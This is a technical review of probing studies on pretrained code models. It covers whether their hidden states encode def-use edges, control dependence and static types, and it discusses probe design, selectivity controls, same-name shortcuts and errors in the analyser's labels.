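# Probing pretrained code models for data dependence, control dependence and static types

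## Dependence, types and the models being probed

Code models are neural networks trained on large collections of program text. While a model processes a program, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each small piece of the text. Probing tests what information those vectors contain. A researcher freezes the model, collects its hidden states and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some fact about the program from them. If the probe predicts the fact accurately on new programs, that is evidence that the hidden states carry it in some form, though the strength of that evidence depends on the experiment's controls.

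Researchers have probed for three kinds of fact that go deeper than a program's layout: which statement supplies a value that another statement reads (data dependence), which condition decides whether a statement runs (control dependence), and what kind of value a variable or expression has (its static type). Compilers and bug finders rely on such facts. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training by Predicting Program Dependencies for Vulnerability Analysis Tasks*, give the example of a use-after-free bug, where a program uses a block of memory after releasing it. To find one, an analyst has to know whether another statement uses the released variable, which is a matter of data dependence, and whether that statement can run after the release, which involves control dependence.

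One short Java function is enough to define all of this:

```java
1   int f(int n) {
2       int s = 0;
3       if (n > 10)
4           s = n;
5       String t = "ok";
6       return s;
    }
```

The function returns n when n is larger than 10, and 0 otherwise. Line 5 does not affect the result and serves as an example of a statement that depends on no other.

### Control flow and data dependence

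A control-flow graph has an edge from one statement to another when the second can run directly after the first. For the function above, the edges are 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 (if the condition is true), 3→5 (if it is false), 4→5 and 5→6. The definitions still in use go back to a 1987 compiler paper, *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, by Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren. It adds two artificial nodes, START and STOP, and requires every node to lie on some path from START to STOP.

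Such a graph fixes the order of statements even where that order doesn't matter. For example, line 5 could just as well come before line 2. Ferrante and colleagues used the two kinds of dependence to build a graph that keeps only the ordering that matters.

Their informal test for data dependence is to swap two statements: if some variable may then have a wrong value, one statement depends on the other. Taken literally, this also ties line 2 to line 4, because setting s to 0 after line 4 would spoil the result. Probing studies mostly work with something narrower, the def-use edge. There is a def-use edge from line i to line j for a variable v when line i sets v, line j reads v, and the control-flow graph has a path from i to j along which no line in between sets v again. The function has four of them:

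- 1→3 and 1→4 for n, which gets its value when a caller invokes the function and which both later lines read;
- 2→6 and 4→6 for s, since either value may be the one that line 6 returns.

The word "may" is needed because which of the two values reaches line 6 depends on n, and an analysis that never runs the program has to keep both edges. Ferrante and colleagues point out that finding a program's exact def-use relations is unsolvable in general, so tools report all the possible ones. If line 3 read `if (n > n)`, line 4 could never run, but an ordinary analysis would still draw the edge 4→6. The labels used to train a probe therefore come from a conservative analysis and can include dependences that never occur.

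The two occurrences of s on lines 2 and 4 refer to the same variable, but no def-use edge joins them because both lines set s and neither reads it. A probe that predicted an edge whenever two occurrences share a name would be right about all four def-use edges in the function but wrong about this pair.

### "Comes from" and "computed from"

Some of the probing literature labels data flow differently. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses a graph whose nodes are individual occurrences of variables, with an edge from one occurrence to another when the second gets its value from the first. For an assignment x = expr, every variable in expr has an edge to x. In the paper's example, a variable x occurs four times, and the last occurrence takes its value from the second or the third and has no edge from the first, so matching names is not enough to identify the edges under this scheme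 either.

Microsoft's script for extracting these edges labels each one "comes from" or "computed from". It walks through the syntax tree and records the places where each name was last set. When it reaches a name already on record, it adds a "comes from" edge from each of those places. When it reaches an assignment, it adds a "computed from" edge from each item on the right-hand side to the variable on the left, then updates the record. After an `if` without an `else`, it merges the records from before and inside the `if`, so s on line 6 has two sources. It goes through each loop body twice so that a value set late in one iteration can reach a read early in the next.

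On the example function the two schemes compare like this:

| Pair of occurrences | Def-use edge | Label from the script |
|---|---|---|
| n on line 1, n on line 3 | yes | comes from |
| n on line 1, n on line 4 | yes | comes from |
| n on line 4, s on line 4 | no | computed from |
| s on line 2, s on line 4 | no | no edge |
| s on line 2, s on line 6 | yes | comes from |
| s on line 4, s on line 6 | yes | comes from |
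| 0 on line 2, s on line 2 | no | comes from |

The difference is clearest in `s = n`. Def-use edges connect that line to line 1, where n got its value, and to line 6, where the function returns s. They leave out the step from n to s within the line, which the script records as "computed from". A probe might recover such an edge from syntax alone, since the two names are on either side of an equals sign.

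The labels also depend partly on the language's grammar. In Java, the script marks `s = n;` as "computed from" and a declaration like `int s = n;` as "comes from", although the value moves the same way in both. In Python, where variables need no declaration, it marks all ordinary assignments as "computed from".

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) trains probes to choose between "comes from", "computed from" and no edge, and *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three labels. *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) takes its dependence graphs from Joern, a program-analysis tool, and predicts edges between whole statements or conditions. Liu and colleagues also start from Joern but narrow each data dependence down to a pair of tokens. Because of these differences,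 the "data flow" scores in these papers do not all measure quite the same thing.

### Control dependence

Line 4 runs only if the condition on line 3 is true, so line 4 is control dependent on line 3. The exact definition uses post-dominance. A node W post-dominates a node V when every path from V to STOP passes through W after leaving V. In the example, line 6 post-dominates all the other lines, and line 5 post-dominates lines 1 to 4. Line 4 post-dominates nothing, because the program can always skip it.

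Ferrante and colleagues then call Y control dependent on X if two conditions hold:

1. some path leads from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node strictly between them;
2. Y does not post-dominate X.

In other words, one branch out of X guarantees that Y runs, and the other may skip it. For X = line 3 and Y = line 4, the path is the single edge 3→4, so the first condition holds with no intermediate lines to check. The second condition also holds because the path 3→5→6 misses line 4. Line 5 fails the second condition with respect to line 3 because it runs whichever way the test turns out.

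The same paper gives a procedure for finding every such pair. It arranges the nodes in a tree in which each node's parent is the nearest node that post-dominates it. In the example, line 5 is the parent of both line 3 and line 4. For each control-flow edge A→B where B does not post-dominate A, the procedure walks up the tree from B until it reaches A's parent, and marks every node before that parent as control dependent on A. Of the function's six edges, only 3→4 qualifies. The walk starts at line 4 and stops at the next node, line 5, because it is line 3's parent, so only line 4 is marked as control dependent on line 3. The remaining lines depend only on the function being entered, which Ferrante and colleagues represent with an extra ENTRY node.

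### What the syntax tree leaves out

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the program nest. Line 4 becomes an assignment node with s and n beneath it, and that node is under the `if` node, next to the condition `n > 10`. Every analysis described so far starts from the source text, usually through this tree, so the text already contains the information needed to derive the dependences, but the nesting alone is not enough.

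Deleting line 3 makes `s = n;` always run. The parts of the tree for lines 2 and 6 don't change, but the def-use edge between those lines disappears because line 4 now always overwrites the 0. Whether two occurrences of a variable are connected therefore depends on what happens on the paths between them, which may run through many other statements.

Control dependence follows the syntax tree more closely than data dependence does. In code made only of plain blocks, loops and conditionals, each with one entry and one exit, a statement depends on the condition it is nested under, so a probe could predict many control dependences from nesting alone. An early exit breaks this correspondence. If line 4 were `return n;`, lines 5 and 6 would become control dependent on line 3, because returning early skips them, even though they would keep their places in the tree, outside the `if`.

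Researchers also cannot assume that variables close together in the tree are close together in a model. Ma and colleagues show a small function in which the variable a in a condition is two steps in the tree from its neighbour b and four steps from another occurrence of a in a return statement. In the hidden states of CodeBERT, an early code model, the first a is closer to the other a (a distance of 65.78) than to b (85.45). This is a single function, and the shared name may be the only reason for the reversed order.

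### Static types

The static type of an expression is the kind of value it has, determined without running the program. In the example, n and s are `int` (whole numbers), t is a `String`, and the condition `n > 10` is a `boolean` (true or false). Java programmers write down the types of n, s and t, and the compiler derives the type of the condition from the comparison. To find the type of s on line 6, the compiler uses the declaration on line 2.

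In other languages, even declarations can omit types. Python and TypeScript have gradual typing, which lets a programmer annotate some variables and not others. The first line of the function in Python could be `def f(n: int):` or `def f(n):`, and the program would run either way. With the unannotated version, a caller can pass 12 or 12.5, and both calls succeed. The intended type of n must then be inferred from the comparison with 10, the other places that call the function, and perhaps the name n itself.

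Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, study type prediction, the task of supplying a missing type annotation. A model predicts a type for an unannotated variable, and the prediction succeeds if the program still passes the type checker with the annotation inserted. They distinguish this from type inference in languages such as OCaml and Haskell, where every variable has a type, written or not, and the compiler finds it by rule. No one has scaled rule-based methods for gradual typing to full modern languages, and companies such as Airbnb, Dropbox and Netflix have each spent several years adding annotations by hand. Missing annotations are useful for probing because, when the type is in the source next to the variable, a probe may only be picking up the word `int`.

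### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a code model processes a program, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often smaller than the names a programmer wrote. Troshin and Chirkova give the example of `getStatus`, which is split into `get` and `Status`. Researchers who want one vector per variable or statement therefore have to combine the vectors of several tokens, usually by averaging them or with a small trained layer that weights them.

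The model turns the n tokens into a list of vectors, H⁰ = [h₁⁰, …, hₙ⁰]. Each layer l takes the list Hˡ⁻¹ from the layer below and computes a new list Hˡ of the same length. The vector hᵢˡ is the hidden state of token i at layer l. CodeBERT has 12 layers, and each of its vectors has 768 numbers. Counting the input vectors, a function of 40 tokens yields 13 × 40 = 520 vectors to probe.

Information moves between tokens through attention. Anand and colleagues give the usual formula,

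softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the vectors from the layer below and d is the length of a vector. The softmax part gives each token a set of weights over the other tokens, positive and adding up to one, and the token's new vector draws on the others in those proportions. A layer does this several times in parallel, with different transformations, and each of these is an attention head. Through attention the vector for s on line 6 can come to reflect what happened to s on lines 2 and 4.

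A model's architecture determines which tokens can influence each other. In an encoder, every token can draw on the whole input. Training typically hides some tokens (15% for CodeBERT), and the model learns to predict them from the context on both sides. In a decoder, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the model learns to predict the next one. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the input, and the decoder generates the output with access to the encoder's vectors.

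In a decoder, the hidden state of s on line 2 cannot reflect the later assignment on line 4, but the hidden state of s on line 6 can. A probe that gets the vectors for both ends of a possible edge may therefore still detect the dependence. Types are harder because the evidence for the type of n is in the function body, which comes after the annotation's position. Many decoders avoid this problem with fill-in-the-middle, a prompt format that puts the text after the gap ahead of the prediction.

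### The probed models

Most of the results come from nine models or model families. They date from 2020 to 2023 and are far weaker than the models in use at the end of 2026.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 2020 | 125 million | encoder, 12 layers |
| GraphCodeBERT | 2020 | about 125 million | encoder, 12 layers |
| PLBART | 2021 | 140 million; large version 400 million | encoder-decoder, 6 + 6 layers; large version 12 + 12 |
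| CodeT5 | 2021 | 60 million (small), 220 million (base) | encoder-decoder, 12 + 12 layers (base) |
| UniXcoder | 2022 | about 125 million | 12 layers, usable as encoder, decoder or both |
| SantaCoder | 2023 | 1.1 billion | decoder, 24 layers |
| CodeT5+ | 2023 | 220 million, 770 million, 2 billion and larger | encoder-decoder, 24 + 24 layers at 770 million |
| StarCoder | 2023 | 15.5 billion; StarCoderBase also at 1 and 7 billion | decoder, 40 layers (15.5 billion) |
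| CodeLlama | 2023 | 7 billion (larger versions exist) | decoder, 32 layers (7 billion) |

The early models closely resemble each other. CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses the architecture of RoBERTa, a model of English text, and was trained on functions in six programming languages, about 2.1 million paired with documentation and 6.4 million without. Guo and colleagues initialized GraphCodeBERT with CodeBERT's trained weights, then trained it on data-flow edges, among other things, which gives it an advantage in any test for those edges.

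In *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation*, Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) masked, deleted or cut out parts of Java and Python functions and of English posts about programming, then trained PLBART to write out the originals with its decoder. CodeT5 has an extra task, according to *CodeT5-RNN* (2026), in which it learns to recognise identifiers, such as the names of variables and functions, and to recover them when they are masked.

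UniXcoder and CodeT5+ can each run as more than one architecture. UniXcoder can work as an encoder, a decoder or an encoder-decoder with the same weights by changing which tokens may attend to which. *CodeT5+* (2023) describes a model whose encoder can run alone to produce vectors for code, and whose decoder can run nearly alone to complete code. It therefore matters which half of an encoder-decoder model supplied the hidden states for a reported result. Ma and colleagues, who expanded their study to include models from 2023, use only the encoder of CodeT5 but test both halves of CodeT5+.

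Published parameter counts sometimes differ. Anand and colleagues list CodeBERT at 220 million parameters and PLBART at 110 million, but the papers that introduced those models give 125 million for CodeBERT and roughly 140 million for PLBART. They also list UniXcoder at 220 million, which is probably too high for a 12-layer model built much like CodeBERT. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between these models and StarCoder, which is more than a hundred times the size of CodeBERT.

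## How a probing experiment is built and what its score can mean

Probing a model for def-use edges starts with a set of programs and a list of the edges in each. Researchers get the list from a static analyser such as Joern. They then turn each pair of places in a program into one input for the probe, and choose which pairs to train and test it on.

### From source code to pairs of vectors

Ma and colleagues first run automatic formatters over their Java and C/C++ programs to make the layout uniform. They use Joern to generate the control-flow and dependence graphs, and a parser to generate the syntax trees. The nodes of these graphs are pieces of source code such as `s = n;`, but the model's vectors belong to tokens, so they match each node with its span, the run of tokens it covers. Liu and colleagues match individual tokens instead. Joern labels each data-dependence edge between two statements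 with a variable's name, and they use the syntax tree to find the token where one statement sets that variable and the token where the other reads it.

Mistakes in this step can go unnoticed. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, read types from the hidden state at the marker that stands for a missing piece of code. In their first runs on CodeLlama, the tokenizer split that marker into four tokens instead of one, and probing accuracy rose when they fixed this.

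Once the frozen model has processed the programs, pooling reduces each span to a single vector. Averaging the k vectors of a span gives

u = (h₁ + … + hₖ) / k,

which is what Troshin and Chirkova do for variables that the tokenizer has split. Ma and colleagues use attention pooling, which in its simplest form is

u = α₁h₁ + … + αₖhₖ, where α = softmax(q·h₁, …, q·hₖ).

The vector q is learned along with the classifier, so the probe can give the semicolon in `s = n;` almost no weight. Because q is learned, pooling is also part of the probe and adds to what the probe can learn by itself.

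The classifier then needs one input made from two vectors, u and v. There are several ways to combine them:

- concatenation puts the vectors end to end, and a linear classifier on the result computes w₁·u + w₂·v + b;
- the difference is u − v, or |u − v| if only the size of each entry matters;
- a bilinear form computes uᵀAv + b, where A is a learned square matrix.

The choice matters a great deal for data flow. A linear classifier on concatenated vectors can only add a score for one occurrence to a score for the other. In the six-line function, n on line 1 has an edge to n on line 3, and s on line 2 has an edge to s on line 6. There is no edge from n on line 1 to s on line 6, or from s on line 2 to n on line 3. The classifier must give both edges a positive score and both non-edges a negative one, but the two edge scores have the same sum as the two non-edge scores. It therefore can't get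 all four pairs right, whatever the hidden states contain. The same limit applies to the plain difference u − v.

A bilinear form can compare the two vectors, and so can a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer. This may be why Troshin and Chirkova found an MLP clearly better than a linear probe on only one task, predicting data-flow edges. The extra flexibility requires more trainable parameters. For vectors of length 768, a linear probe on their concatenation has 1,537 parameters and a bilinear probe has 589,825.

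Training and testing should use different programs, because pairs from the same function share vectors. Choosing the layer also requires separate data, since picking the best of twelve layers on the test programs inflates the reported score. Troshin and Chirkova split their data into four parts, choose the layer on one of them and average the results over the other three.

### Scoring a rule that only compares names

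Accuracy is the share of pairs that the probe gets right. It can be misleading when edges are rare, so Ma and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of edges and non-edges that the probe classifies correctly. FP is the number of non-edges that it classifies as edges, and FN is the number of edges that it misses. The score is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for guessing and −1 when every prediction is wrong.

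The six-line function has seven variable occurrences: three of n, three of s and one of t. They form 21 unordered pairs, four of which are def-use edges. A probe that always predicted "no edge" would be right on 17 of the 21 pairs, an accuracy of 0.81. Its MCC would be 0/0, which researchers conventionally count as 0.

Now take the rule "same name means edge". Six pairs share a name. Four of them are the edges, and the other two are the assignments to s on lines 2 and 4 and the reads of n on lines 3 and 4. The rule therefore has 4 true positives, 2 false positives, 15 true negatives and no false negatives. Its accuracy is 19/21, or 0.90, and

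MCC = (4 × 15 − 2 × 0) / √(6 × 4 × 17 × 15) = 60 / √6120 = 0.77.

A probe could reach this score using only the identity of each token, without any information about which assignment reaches which read. A model's hidden states are likely to preserve token identity.

The score also depends on which non-edges the researcher includes. Most pairs in a program have no edge, so researchers often draw as many non-edges at random as there are edges. With four random non-edges from the function, there is a 57% chance that none of them pairs two occurrences of the same name, in which case the rule classifies every pair correctly.

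| Test pairs | Edges | Non-edges with different names | Non-edges with the same name | Accuracy of the rule | MCC of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 pairs | 4 | 15 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Edges and four random non-edges (most likely draw) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edges and same-name non-edges only | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

The problem gets worse in longer functions. Suppose a function has ten variables that occur four times each, and half of the same-name pairs are edges. Of the 780 pairs of occurrences, 30 are edges, 30 are non-edges with the same name, and 720 are non-edges with different names. Only 4% of randomly drawn non-edges would share a name. On a balanced sample, the rule would have an expected accuracy of 98% and an MCC of about 0.96, compared with 0.69 on all pairs.

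A test would expose the shortcut if it included same-name pairs without an edge: two reads of a variable, two assignments to it, or an assignment and a read with another assignment always in between. If the test set had equal numbers of these pairs and real edges, the shortcut would be right half the time.

Troshin and Chirkova draw their "no edge" examples at random from pairs of syntax-tree nodes of suitable types. They compare their probes with a baseline that predicts the most frequent label for each pair of tokens. This baseline can capture that two occurrences of a common name like `i` often have an edge between them, but it can't apply a general "same name" rule to names absent from its training data. That rule would miss the "computed from" edges that their labels also include, since these usually join different names.

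A long distance between the two occurrences doesn't rule out the shortcut either. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) gives two examples of long-range data flow, spanning 1,099 and 1,486 tokens. One links two occurrences of `positions` and the other links two occurrences of `start_time`, so comparing names is enough to find both links. Renaming every variable to `var1`, `var2` and so on, as Troshin and Chirkova do in one experiment, removes the meaning of the names but doesn't make matching them any harder.

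For probes on whole statements, a similar rule is to predict a data dependence whenever two statements mention the same variable. On the 15 pairs formed by the function's six lines, this rule has an accuracy of 0.87 and an MCC of 0.74. A probe's MCC in that range is therefore not evidence about data flow until it is compared with the rule's score on the same pairs.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe

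A flexible probe may learn the task from its training labels instead of reading the answer off the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 model of English, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this only by recognising each word and memorising its random label. Their measure is

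selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They did the same for a task closer to finding def-use edges, namely finding the word that a given word attaches to in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its control task randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
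|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical edge | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical edge | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising random labels. Hewitt and Liang reduced this memorisation by cutting the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10, which raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is harder to recover there.

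However, high selectivity would not rule out the same-name shortcut. A control task for def-use edges would assign a random label to each pair of names, such as (n, n) or (n, s). A probe that only checked whether the two names match would do well on the real labels but no better than chance on the random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds a control around a suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer. The suspected shortcut is the state's position in that reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so a probe that uses only position does equally well on the real and shuffled labels. For data flow, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels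 among same-name pairs. The name rule would then get 19 of the function's 21 pairs right before and after the shuffle, so its selectivity would be 0.

Selectivity figures from different papers are not always comparable. Gorgone and Carcassi assign random labels to examples rather than to words. Memorising these labels does not help a probe on new examples, so control accuracy stays near chance however flexible the probe is. With eight types, their selectivity is roughly accuracy minus 12.5 percentage points and is of little use for detecting memorisation.

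There is also a dispute over whether probes should be simple at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the best-performing probe, even if it is complex. They treat probing as an estimate of the information that a vector h carries about a label z,

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the label and H(z | h) is what remains of it when h is known. A probe's expected prediction loss can't be lower than H(z | h), so a better probe gives a closer estimate. They also object that control tasks look nothing like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, and the best strategy is pure memorisation.

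*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe alone can learn the random labels. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. However, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) found that control tasks and the alternative from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues lead to nearly the same choice of probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe's capacity.

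For code, showing that hidden states contain the information needed to predict the labels does not distinguish between models that preserve their input, because the source text already determines the labels. As Hewitt and Liang note for any lossless encoding, a large enough probe with enough training data could learn to do the whole analysis itself. It would then score perfectly on all of these models. The models can still differ in how easy the labels are to extract, and judging that requires considering the probe's size as well as its accuracy. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats probing as a trade-off between the two.

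Simple probes can also miss information, because a model may store a relation in a non-linear form. After Hewitt and Liang tuned their probes for selectivity, an MLP was still more accurate than the bilinear probe on grammatical edges (92.8 against 91.0), and they concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some of the information about the trees. A low score from a linear probe on def-use edges is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the information, because a linear probe on concatenated vectors can't represent the relation.

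### Errors in the labels

A probe's score measures agreement with the analyser, and analysers make mistakes. One major cause is aliasing, where two names refer to the same data:

```java
List<Integer> a = new ArrayList<>();
List<Integer> b = a;
b.add(1);
return a;
```

The third line changes the list that the fourth returns, but the two lines share no variable name. *Falcon* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how pointers and references obscure def-use information in this way, and *Data Flows in You* (2025) names aliasing as one root cause of the general unsolvability that Ferrante and colleagues pointed out. An extractor that only follows names would label the last two lines "no edge". A probe that detected the real dependence would then be marked wrong, and the same-name rule would be marked right.

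*COMEX* (Das, Mathews and colleagues, 2023) reports that the extractor behind GraphCodeBERT's data-flow labels mishandles variable scope and data flow through loops, and does not follow values from one function into another. The paper's own tool fixes these problems but only approximates aliasing, because it has to work on incomplete code.

Joern can report false connections and miss real ones. According to *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025), its data-flow engine assumes that every input of an unknown function may affect every output, which adds dependences that may not exist. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two Python programs and compared the functions that executed with Joern's call graph, which records which functions call which. In one program, the graph had no path from the entry points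 to 123 functions, but 113 of them ran. This error rate is not typical, because they had picked programs on which Joern disagreed with a call graph made by hand. Missing calls also matter less for probing studies that look inside one function at a time.

Random errors in the analyser's labels lower the score that even a perfect probe could reach. Systematic errors can raise scores, because a probe can learn to reproduce them and have those predictions counted as correct.

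### Baselines

Whether a score is high depends on what a simpler method would achieve. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual comparisons, including always predicting the most common label, probing plain word vectors and probing a network with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on a network with random weights that processed ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% on parts of speech, almost as high as the 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer.

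A baseline can also test for one suspected shortcut, such as prompt length. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether a linear probe could predict if code from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would pass its tests before the model had written any of it. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and reached an AUC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. But a classifier that received only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657.

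Di Cicco then fitted each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers as a linear function of prompt length, subtracted the fitted values and trained the probe again. The AUC fell only to 0.842. Some non-linear information about length could have remained, but three non-linear classifiers given only the length reached an AUC of at most 0.657. Length therefore explains only a small part of the probe's success, though the prompt could reflect task difficulty in other ways. For def-use edges, the corresponding baselines would be one classifier given only whether the two names match and another given only the distance between them.

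### Decodable and used

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that a property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the hidden states. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that this doesn't show whether the model uses the property. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its score doesn't depend on the model's output. The hidden states could encode which assignment reaches a read simply because it follows from other information they encode, without the model using it to predict the next token.

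Belinkov describes two kinds of experiment showing that a model may not use a property that a probe can decode. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for a property and removed the directions the probes relied on from the hidden states. Removing an easily decoded property in this way could leave the model's predictions largely unharmed. By contrast, an earlier study by Giulianelli and colleagues found that using a probe to adjust hidden states improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement on examples designed to test it. Determining whether a model uses a decodable property therefore requires changing the hidden states and observing the output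 in each case.

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap in code models. They gave models short Python programs whose result was a single digit and trained linear probes to read that digit from each layer. They also copied the same hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where both methods eventually succeeded, the probe could read the digit an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the model could produce it from the copied state. This second test is demanding because only one token's vector carries over. A hidden state that fails it might still contribute to the answer when the rest of the program is available.

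## Classifiers that predict single data-flow edges

Troshin and Chirkova trained probes to tell which pairs of tokens in a program have a data-flow edge between them. For most of the models they tested, the probe did about as well as a rule that only checks whether the two tokens are the same. Because a linear probe can't compare two tokens, this result is only limited evidence that the models don't encode data flow.

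### The edge task

Troshin and Chirkova took 10,000 Java functions, removed the comments and line breaks, and cut off anything after the first 512 tokens. They probed CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeGPT2 (a decoder with 117 million parameters), plus BERT, a model of English text, for comparison. For each layer, they trained a separate linear classifier that took the concatenated hidden states of two tokens and predicted "comes from", "computed from" or no edge. They scored each classifier with four-fold cross-validation. About half of the token pairs had an edge, and the rest were drawn at random from pairs without one.

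The test error was 0.206 for CodeT5's encoder and 0.214 for PLBART's, so the probe was wrong on about one pair in five. GraphCodeBERT did best, as expected from its training on data-flow edges, and BERT did worse than the code models.

The baseline predicts "comes from" when the two tokens are the same and "no edge" when they differ. Troshin and Chirkova plot its error without giving the number, but they say most of the models perform similarly to it. They found that the baseline described earlier, which picks the most common label for each particular pair of tokens, works about equally well.

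The paper reports these results inconsistently. A second table gives lower edge errors, 0.161 for CodeT5's encoder and 0.167 for PLBART's. The conclusion also lists data flow among the properties the models capture, while the abstract says they lack understanding of code semantics. The second table and the conclusion's remark are probably left over from an earlier version of the experiments. The higher errors are safer to use because they accompany the comparison with the same-name rule.

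### How far names can go

The task should be hard because two occurrences of a variable can have the same name but no data-flow edge between them. In Troshin and Chirkova's example, a function introduces a variable b, reads it in a condition and reads it again later. The last b has an edge from the place that introduced it but none from the condition. As shown earlier, though, random sampling rarely produces same-name pairs without an edge.

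The six-line Java function from the start shows how much a rule can achieve without such pairs. GraphCodeBERT's script finds seven edges in it. Four join occurrences of the same variable, and three join the two sides of an assignment or declaration (0 and s on line 2, n and s on line 4, "ok" and t on line 5). Suppose the test set also contains seven random non-edges, none with matching names, as would happen in about two thirds of random draws:

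| Kind of pair | Pairs | Same-name rule gets right | Same-name rule plus assignments gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, same variable | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Edge, two sides of an assignment or declaration | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No edge, different names | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Error | | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The same-name rule has an error of 3/14, or 0.21, which happens to be close to the published figures. A rule that also recognised assignments would make no mistakes here, but it would wrongly connect the two assignments to s if that pair came up, because it ignores which assignment can reach which read. So even a probe that clearly beat the baseline on this kind of test set might not be detecting data flow.

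The linear probes can't compare the two vectors, so they couldn't have been matching names. Their accuracy of about 79% must have come from information in each vector separately, such as whether the token is a constant or a variable that receives a value.

### Why a bigger probe helped only here

Troshin and Chirkova's larger probe was a three-layer neural network with 128 units in its hidden layers. It clearly beat their linear probe only on data-flow edges.

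The other tasks give the probe a single vector, for one token, one variable or the whole function. If a linear probe succeeds on such a task, the model has already gathered the relevant context into that vector. The edge task gives the probe two vectors, one for each occurrence, and the probe has to relate them. The larger network's advantage suggests that the models store information that helps predict an edge when the two vectors are compared, rather than a separate signal in each that can be added together.

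The larger probe could be using something as simple as the variable's name. The linear probe scored about the same as the same-name rule, so the larger probe probably beat that rule, but it could do so just by matching names and recognising assignments. It can also learn much more of the comparison from its training labels because it has far more weights. With vectors of length 768, its first layer alone has about 197,000, while the whole linear probe has about 4,600. Training the same network on only the identities of the two tokens would show how much of its improvement depends on the models' processing of the context.

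### Declared and misused variables

Two of the study's other tasks concern variables but do not involve predicting edges. In "is variable declared", Troshin and Chirkova pick a variable declaration in a function and insert a statement that prints the variable at a random later point. Sometimes that point is outside the block that contains the declaration, where the variable no longer exists and Java reports an error. The probe receives the hidden state of the inserted variable and predicts whether the use is valid. Its error was 0.014 for CodeT5's encoder and 0.042 for PLBART's, substantially lower than the error of a baseline that always predicts "declared".

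A variable must be in scope for a statement to read its value, so being in scope is necessary for a def-use edge, but it doesn't determine which assignment supplies the value. In the six-line function, a statement printing s would be valid anywhere between line 2 and line 6, whether s held 0 or n. Because scope follows the nesting of blocks, this task is closer to syntax than to data dependence. The probe may also be detecting only that the model assigns the inserted name a low probability. Working code almost never uses a variable outside its scope, so the model could do this without tracing the name to a declaration.

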